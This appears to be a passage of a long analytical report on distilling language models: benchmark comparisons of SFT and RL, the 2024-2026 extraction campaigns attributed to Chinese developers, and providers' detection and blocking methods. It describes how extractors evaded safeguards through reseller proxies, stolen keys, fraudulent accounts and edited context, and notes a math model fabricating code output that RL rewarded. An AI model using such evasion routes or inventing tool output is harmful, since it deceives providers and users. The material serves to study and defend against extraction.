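Later student models were trained on text that showed how the teacher reached its answers. The s1 student solved 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems before training and 50.0% after it. Its score rose to 56.7% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and added the word "Wait" to its reasoning trace, which often led it to find a mistake. Its teacher scored 60.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so training added seven correct answers, "Wait" added two more, and the student then trailed its teacher by one. The gain from training is less likely to be due to chance than the two smaller differences.

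The result fits Gudibande and colleagues' account better than it first seems. A thousand examples can't teach a model much new mathematics, so the student presumably already knew most of what it needed and learned from them to work through problems at length. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on knowledge, rose only from 49.0% to 56.6%.

DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to train a series of smaller open-weight models by SFT alone. Epoch AI compares several of them with R1 itself:

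| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion active parameters) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored far above s1's 56.7%, but it was trained on 800 times as many examples. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's, but little more than a third of its score on AIME. A developer that tested the smallest student only on MATH would greatly underestimate how much ability it had lost.

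This also makes it hard to estimate how much computation distillation saves. Epoch AI finds that the distilled models needed at least hundreds of times less pretraining computation when measured by MATH, but only several times less when measured by GPQA. It guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and notes that distilled models are often worse at recalling facts.

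### Distillation, RL and both in sequence

If a follower has the means to do RL, it may wonder whether it needs a teacher at all. Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, tested this on eight small base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model on the same questions, either by RL or by SFT on a teacher's answers. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through RL, except for the smallest student, which had a smaller teacher. It answered each question once. For the five models with at most 3 billion parameters, they also tried distillation followed by RL. The scores are averages over GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and two sets of competition problems:

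| Base model | Before | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not tested |
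| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not tested |

RL beat distillation in every case but one, and using both in sequence scored highest wherever it was tested. The sequence beat RL alone by 6 or 7 points for Gemma and Llama, but by only about 1 point or less for the Qwen models, a difference that could be noise.

The exception arises from the way Qwen2.5-Math solves problems. It often writes Python code, which it can't run, and then makes up the output. Its answers are right often enough that RL reinforces the habit. The teacher's answers contained no code, so distillation removed the habit.

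Javaheri and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. RL gave higher pass@1 (ordinary accuracy), but distillation gave higher pass@k when k was large.

A hypothetical test with two problems shows how both can be true. After RL, a model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. After distillation instead, it solves the first 40% of the time and the second 5% of the time. The RL model's accuracy is 45%, and the distilled model's is 22.5%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the RL model still solves only the first, but the distilled model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of solving the second at least once is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or about 99.9%.

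The rare successes make distillation a good preparation for RL. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, has nothing to reinforce if every attempt at a question fails, so a model that never solves the second problem learns nothing from it. If the model solves it 5% of the time, it has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used per question. RL can then make such successes more frequent.

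Javaheri and colleagues trace the difference to what each method penalises. Let t(y) be the teacher's probability for an answer y and s(y) the student's. Distillation in effect minimises

Σ t(y) ln( t(y) / s(y) ),

which becomes very large if the teacher often gives an answer that the student almost never would. The student therefore has to spread its probability over all the teacher's ways of solving a problem, including some that it carries out badly. It can then solve more problems occasionally, but makes more mistakes on a single attempt.

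For RL, they prove that a common version, with a bonus for varied answers, minimises the same expression with the roles reversed:

Σ s(y) ln( s(y) / t(y) )

Here t describes an imaginary perfect teacher that gives nearly all its probability to correct answers and spreads it evenly among them. Because each term is weighted by s(y), the student is penalized for wrong answers it gives but very little for correct ones it leaves out. If two methods are equally good and the student uses only one of them, the first expression is infinite and the second is 0.69. RL therefore tends to settle on methods that already work, which makes the student more reliable but can make it lose some rare solutions.

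This account describes idealised losses, and the experiments behind it covered only small models and mathematics. Other researchers have found distillation better than RL, as DeepSeek did for some model sizes. The teacher may explain part of the disagreement. DeepSeek's student models had hundreds of thousands of examples from a far stronger model, while the Oxford student models had one answer per question from a teacher that was often not much better than a model trained with RL alone. Whether distillation or RL works better probably depends on such details. The case for combining them is stronger, and Epoch AI also expects followers to need large-scale RL of their own for reasoning across many kinds of task.

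### When a teacher is worth having

Distillation can also replace part of pretraining. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out how a student's performance depends on the computation spent on it and on its teacher. If a developer needs only one student and would have to train the teacher as well, ordinary pretraining is the better use of the computation. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation works better at first, but ordinary pretraining catches up once the computation passes a threshold that rises with the size of the student.

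A follower is in a favourable position because the provider has already paid for the teacher. But Busbridge and colleagues assume that the developer can run the teacher itself and read its probabilities. For a follower that pays by the token for text, the teacher would stop being worthwhile much sooner.

A developer training on another model's outputs also has to decide what to ask that model for. In *ReAD*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into one with 8 billion parameters, using each run's whole token budget to train a single ability. They covered eight abilities, including mathematics, code, tool use and handling several languages, and measured all eight after each run. Training on one ability always changed others. These side effects were weak and scattered with 20 million tokens, but with 150 million some of the other abilities clearly got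 worse, even as the chosen one improved more.

The returns also shrank. The abilities that improved most gained more between 20 and 80 million tokens than between 80 and 150 million, although the second step added more tokens. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the student throughout training and moving the budget to whatever the final task still needs. Otherwise, a follower that collects only coding answers could end up with a model that codes better but follows instructions less well, and learn of the problem only from customer complaints.

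### Choosing a teacher the student can follow

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Interconnects reports many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse, and calls matching teachers to students a research problem. A long, intricate reasoning trace may be correct but useless to a small model that can't reproduce its steps. But a better teacher did help s1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1's creators later replaced the Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1, and they describe the resulting model as better. It had 32 billion parameters, which may have been enough to reproduce the steps in R1's traces.

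In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a small student model to help select its own training examples. The 32-billion-parameter teacher generated its reasoning in pieces, with 16 versions of the first piece, 8 of the second and 4 of each later one. At each step, the program kept the version to which the 1.5-billion-parameter student gave the highest average probability, and the teacher continued from there. Only reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer went into the training set.

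On five mathematics tests, the student averaged 34.9%, compared with 29.0% after standard distillation. The teacher averaged 73.9%, so most of the gap remained even with well-chosen traces. The method also depended on a first round of ordinary SFT on 3,000 traces. Without it, the student averaged 29.1%, about the same as with standard distillation. A follower would have trouble using this method with a closed model, because the student has to see each piece of the reasoning before the teacher writes the next.

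Interconnects offers a counterexample to Gudibande and colleagues' view that a student could hardly do better than its teacher. For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of its larger Claude Opus, which Interconnects attributes largely to good distillation from versions of Opus. This is an outsider's interpretation, and Anthropic could use versions of Opus that no customer had. A follower that overtakes its teacher will more likely do so through its own RL, where the student can find solutions that the teacher never wrote.

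## The reported extraction campaigns, 2024 to 2026

American companies and government agencies have accused at least eight Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation, meaning distillation that breaks a provider's terms. The accusers usually make three claims: that the developer collected a closed model's outputs, that it trained on them, and that this improved its own model. The published evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the other two, and most of it comes from the companies whose models the developers allegedly copied.

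### Who accused whom

The accusations began with DeepSeek. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had some evidence of distillation but did not publish it. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives committee on China, which it also made public (FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*, 2026). According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences.

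The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. It suggests that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google attributes such campaigns to companies and researchers all over the world but names none of them. In written testimony to Congress, Mahmood nevertheless cites the report to support the statement that Google and other American companies have accused Chinese ones. Google chose this single campaign as an example, so its size doesn't indicate how often people try to copy Gemini.

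Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gave much more detail. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model partway through that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These are good reasons for blaming particular companies, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

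In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gave counts for five of them.

By then, the US government had taken up the matter. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign actors of copying American models to release ones that appear to match them at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale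 Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the models each allegedly used as teachers. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out, they don't say that it directed them.

### What the counts include

Google and Anthropic published these figures:

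| Accused | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | – | Google, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
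| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Anthropic, September 2026 |

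Adding the two Alibaba figures would double-count exchanges from 1 May to 5 June, a period both figures cover. If the traffic reported in the June letter was steady, about 23 million of its 28.8 million exchanges fell in that period, and the combined total is about 157 million, not 180 million.

The two figures also imply a sudden change. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell in May and early June, another 122 million must have come in the 56 days that followed, or

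122 million / 56 ≈ 2.2 million a day.

That is more than three times the average in the June letter, and not far below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Either Alibaba greatly increased its traffic after the letter, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba earlier requests that it had missed in June, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

The amount of training data in an exchange is also unclear. If an exchange is one request and one response, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune its smaller models, and Alibaba's 151 million would be almost 200 times those 800,000. But an AI agent fixing a bug may send a request each time it opens a file or runs a test. If each task took 100 exchanges, 151 million exchanges would cover only about 1.5 million tasks.

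Followers also used Claude for work that produced no training examples. Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, and Anthropic says Zhipu used most of them to clean data it had already collected. Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build RL environments and research model architectures. This may have helped Alibaba as much as the distillation did. Anthropic doesn't say whether its count separates engineers' coding sessions from model answers collected for training.

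Attribution is another possible source of error. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If several companies share a pool of accounts, identifying the pool is not enough to determine which company sent each request. The account totals are also hard to reconcile. The June letter gives a total of almost 25,000, while the September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second of unstated size.

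Anthropic has its own interests in these disclosures. It supports export controls on chips and used the campaigns to argue for them in its February post. It was also preparing to sell shares when it accused Alibaba, and Osmonbekov (2026) connects the accusation with the question of whether a leading AI company can defend its advantage. The planned sale could have influenced Anthropic in either direction, since a company about to go public may want its rivals to look dishonest but has little reason to tell investors that those rivals can copy its product. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), which is otherwise sympathetic to the American companies, warns that Anthropic's figures are allegations that nobody has independently verified.

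Even so, Anthropic is very unlikely to have invented the campaigns. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, and Anthropic says other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic's totals could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion that Chinese developers collected Claude's outputs on a large scale.

### How the outputs reached followers

The simplest route is to open accounts with the provider, or with a cloud company that offers its models, and send the prompts directly. Chinese companies that do this with Claude break Anthropic's rules whatever their purpose, because Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Even a Chinese engineer who uses Claude to fix a web page violates the terms, which is one reason to ask what an account was used for before counting it as part of a distillation campaign.

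Many requests instead go through reseller proxies, which relay them to the provider and conceal who is asking. Chinese users call these services transfer stations. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and carried the developers' requests along with other customers'. SCSP notes that using such a service does not prove a customer is distilling anything, since many people just want a model they cannot otherwise buy.

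A proxy can also keep copies of the conversations it relays. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime did not have to send those prompts itself, so a provider that looked only for unusual requests could miss this kind of collection. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy, which offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect training data. That is plausible, though reselling access to popular models can also be a business in its own right.

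According to Anthropic, some followers sent their own customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi or a DeepSeek model sometimes received answers that Claude had written. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company entered internal code and working passwords into Kimi, apparently unaware that they would reach Anthropic. Xiaomi instead answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later ran them through Claude to produce training data.

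Customers' requests are valuable because they cover the work people want done. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building an SFT dataset. But a company might also relay requests because it is short of chips or because customers prefer Claude's answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges for training, so the number of relayed requests is only an upper limit on how many exchanges Moonshot could have trained on from this source.

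### Chatbot text on the web

A follower can also train on a closed model's outputs without intending to. People post chatbot answers on forums, blogs and code-sharing sites, and developers collect much of their pretraining text from the web.

When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company acknowledged that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included such text on purpose. It also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. As a further check, DeepSeek applied its RL method to an Alibaba model released before o1 and reported that this model also learned to reason better.

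Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told *Nature* that he could not rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's outputs. He added that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without such outputs. Mahmood points to DeepSeek's description of using external data to improve R1, but external data does not have to come from a closed model. DeepSeek's statements concern R1 and its base model, so they don't apply to Anthropic's accusations about 2026.

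One popular test for distillation is whether a model identifies itself as another company's model, but web text makes this test less reliable. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on answers from OpenAI's API, but the web already contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing. Lambert thinks Chinese models call themselves Claude because of supervised fine-tuning on Claude's answers and reasoning. His explanation is more convincing for Claude than for ChatGPT, because the web probably contains much less text in which a chatbot calls itself Claude. Even so, a model calling itself Claude doesn't show how many of Claude's answers the developer used, or whether the developer collected them itself.

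### The dates in the joint advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI go further than saying that companies collected outputs, and link particular teachers to particular students. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those teachers existed:

| Teacher named in the advisory | Release | First version of V3 or R1 released later |
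|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
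| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not OpenAI product names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

Part of the problem goes away if the agencies were using "R1" and "V3" as names for whole families of models. DeepSeek could then have used Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews for R1-0528. It would have had only six days to use Claude Sonnet 4 for that version, and about two weeks to use GPT-5 for V3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits only if "V3" includes V3.2 and the campaign lasted beyond mid-2025, so the list of teachers and the stated period cannot both be correct.

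MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can be true only of a later version, such as M2.1 in December. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run without OpenAI's API.

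The campaigns may still have happened despite these errors. According to Bloomberg's report about Microsoft, DeepSeek collected the data in autumn 2024, early enough for both original models and when GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available. The agencies may also have evidence they can't publish. But in their company-by-company account they give rough quantities at best, such as billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data for Z.ai, and don't explain how they matched teacher models to student models, so readers can check little except the dates.

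The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the data DeepSeek got through distillation. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure covers only V3's official training and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Including the price of the data would add little, since 4 billion tokens of answers would cost between $40,000 and $100,000 at the API prices used earlier, or less than 2% of $5.6 million. The larger omission would be the research that the answers allowed DeepSeek to skip, which has no obvious price.

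In its largest claim, Anthropic says that transcripts from the Alibaba campaign helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released its first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, so the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from May onwards can't have gone into them. Those exchanges could have contributed to later releases, and Alibaba may have collected other outputs before May.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

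The most disputed claim is that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Kratsios made the claim on 22 July. According to CyberScoop, he did not explain how the government knew. The September advisory repeats the claim and says Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data.

Moonshot released K3 on 15 or 16 July, depending on the source. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 on 12 June (The News International, *Fable 5 returns*, 2026), three days after its launch (John, *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls*, 2026), and restored access on 1 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 for about 18 days across those two periods before K3 came out. Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave 1 July as the date Fable 5 went public, and joked that training a new model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen,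 *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

That is far too short to pretrain a model, but the accusation doesn't require it. Suppose K3 uses 50 billion parameters for each token. One pass of SFT over 4 billion tokens of Fable 5's answers would then take

6 × 50 billion × 4 billion = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations,

or about an hour on a thousand chips at the speed DeepSeek achieved. Moonshot could have collected some answers in June and added them to a model that was almost finished.

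Lambert's objection is therefore better than Xian's. He argues that an initial SFT dataset is only the start of a long process in which the developer generates and filters more data and then trains the model extensively with RL. Data collected in June would have arrived too late for most of that process, so he thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

Anthropic's report gives little support to the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 for K3. It covers activity Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, and says only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in its ten-day example went to Opus models. Moonshot might have bought Fable 5 transcripts from someone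 else, or the government might have information that Anthropic left out. On the public evidence, though, Moonshot probably trained on outputs from older Claude models.

Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, dates the model's release to 16 June 2026. Anthropic saw Zhipu extracting data from Opus 4.8 over ten days in June but doesn't say which ten. If they came after the release, that data could only have helped a later model.

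### What the accused companies and China replied

The companies have mostly kept quiet. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment in September. Anthropic's detailed accusations have therefore not received an equally detailed answer, though silence is not an admission, particularly from companies that might face sanctions.

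Others have replied for them. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. He called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to protect a monopoly. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime itself.

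China's Ministry of Commerce called the K3 accusation baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, pointing to the short interval between the Chinese and American releases. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry described distillation as a neutral and common practice and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

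The argument about short intervals is somewhat persuasive for K3, but not for student models released months after their alleged teachers. The comparison with American companies also omits that DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to train on its outputs, while Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude's outputs to build a competing model. Whether breaking those terms amounts to theft is a separate dispute. Several AI experts quoted by Shen objected that copyright does not protect a model's outputs.

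### Whether the outputs made the models better

Anthropic has some evidence that followers did more than collect its outputs. It describes how Alibaba turned saved transcripts into SFT data, and says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. In a case like SenseTime's, Anthropic may have been able to read the follower's code and plans in its own logs, which would be much better evidence of training than the number of requests. Anthropic has not published the logs.

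It is much harder to show that the training helped. In February, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September, it added that its own research had found large gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report doesn't describe the experiments. The experiments are evidence that such data can improve a student model. They don't measure how much Qwen or Kimi gained, since those models also had their own pretraining and RL.

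The NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies must have expected some benefit, but the size of their effort is weak evidence that they gained much, especially when the outputs cost little compared with training a leading model.

Lambert expects the opposite trend. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of good answers to learn from. He expects those answers to account for less of the final performance as developers do more RL afterwards. He also dismisses Anthropic's reports that DeepSeek used Claude in RL-style data work, saying they involved very few samples. That is fair for the 150,000 exchanges from February, but not for the 12.1 million from July.

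The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the closed model's outputs, and compare the results. Only the followers have the data and base models to do this, and publishing the comparison would mean admitting they had collected the outputs.

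## Detecting and blocking extraction through an API

A provider that suspects unauthorised distillation has to work out from its own records which customers are collecting training data. It can block them, give them less to learn from, or look for traces of its outputs in the models that followers release. These defences can also affect honest customers, who often send the same kinds of request.

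### What the provider sees

The provider knows how each customer registered and paid, when their requests arrive, and which network addresses the requests come from. It can also read the prompts. It learns much less about customers who come through a reseller proxy.

A single prompt rarely shows how the sender will use the answer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which a bank employee might send for ordinary work. An innocent explanation becomes much less likely when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations targeting the same narrow ability.

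The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, and for new accounts that hit their usage limit immediately. CyberInsider lists further signals from the same advisory, including automated activity around the clock and one account used from several network addresses. Honest customers can also show most of these signals. A start-up that has just launched a product may go from no requests to its limit in a day, and a programming agent can run all night.

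Large campaigns can also look small from inside a single account. Moonshot relayed its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, the ten-day batch described earlier comes to

300,000 / (5,380 × 10) ≈ 5.6 requests per account per day,

which is less than many people send a chatbot. Even at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 each. An engineer running several programming agents could plausibly send that many.

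### Identity checks and bans

The earliest defence is to screen customers before they send any requests. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China and has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says followers exploited most often to open fraudulent accounts. It also asks some existing customers to prove who they are. Anthropic says that signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country can trigger this check, and that accounts that fail it lose access.

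Reseller proxies get around such checks with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. A stolen key belongs to a real customer who may have passed every check, and blocking it also cuts off that customer. Regional limits are no harder to evade, since most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little if the proxy has thousands more. When Anthropic banned one of the pools that Alibaba used, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. This must slow followers down and cost them some money, but outsiders can't tell how much because Anthropic reports the number of exchanges it detected, not the number its checks prevented.

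### Classifiers and false alarms

Anthropic screens incoming requests with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise extraction. It says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident they are part of an extraction campaign. Some of the classifiers are built to detect prompts designed to make Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data.

Even an excellent classifier will mostly flag honest customers if extraction is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and 1 in every 1,000 is an extractor, meaning an account that someone is using to collect training data. The classifier catches 99% of extractors and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It will flag

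100 × 99% = 99 extractors and 99,900 × 1% = 999 honest accounts,

or about ten honest accounts for each extractor. A flagged account has only a 9% chance of being an extractor. For nine in ten flagged accounts to be extractors, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one honest account in 9,000.

Linking accounts is a better way to reduce the errors. Suppose the provider groups accounts that share a payment method, and acts only when the classifier flags at least 5 accounts in a group of 20. If each honest account has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the provider would act against an honest group less than once in 700,000 cases. It would almost certainly catch a group of 20 extractors.

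Real accounts aren't independent, though. Twenty employees of one company may all set off the alarm by running the same program. Followers can also make their accounts harder to recognise as a group. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns of requests and coordinated timing, but found Moonshot's campaign harder to spot because it used several kinds of account. Proxies make extraction even harder to detect by mixing it with other customers' requests.

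A follower can split its prompts between providers and cloud companies so that each sees only part of the campaign. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that these companies compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing AI companies have no established system for sharing information on the scale the agencies want. It adds that the agencies' advisory doesn't say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

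### Summarised reasoning and locked context

A provider can also give every customer less to train on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return summaries of their models' reasoning traces instead of the full traces. Anthropic's API adds a reference to the full trace, so Claude can use that reasoning later in the conversation without the customer seeing it.

Providers have also limited how customers can steer a model towards revealing its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped customers with new API accounts from changing the system prompt, tools or messages that came before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, after noticing that attackers often edited this earlier context. Honest developers edit it too, for example to save tokens by shortening a long conversation, which may be why the restriction applies only to new accounts. Anthropic has also removed prefill, which let customers write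 the beginning of the model's answer, from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models.

Hidden traces have leaked from some closed models despite these measures, but a follower may not need the traces. Javaheri and colleagues compared students trained on full traces with students whose training data came only from summaries and final answers. They began with an open-weight teacher because its full traces were available for comparison. Right after distillation, the student that had learned from summaries scored lower. After both students went through RL, they scored essentially the same on two sets of competition problems, and both beat a student trained by RL alone.

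The researchers then used smaller closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as teachers. For the Anthropic and OpenAI models, students again performed similarly to those trained on full traces. For the Google model, they had no student trained on full traces for comparison. The researchers told all three companies about the results before publishing.

This comparison may miss some disadvantages of summaries. It left out the easier school problems in GSM8K, where students trained on summaries sometimes forgot more of what they had known. Every student had at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues expect a similar result for agents that write code, because customers see the steps an agent takes between its first instruction and its final answer, but they haven't tested this. Summaries also have uses besides preventing distillation. They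 can hide a model's memorised passwords from customers, and they leave a follower with extra work.

### Worse answers for suspected extractors

A banned follower knows it has been caught and can switch accounts. If the provider instead quietly gives a suspected extractor worse answers, the follower may waste money on them and weaken its own model by training on them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this approach and say providers should make the changes subtle. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies intend it for cases where the provider is highly confident that the user is extracting.

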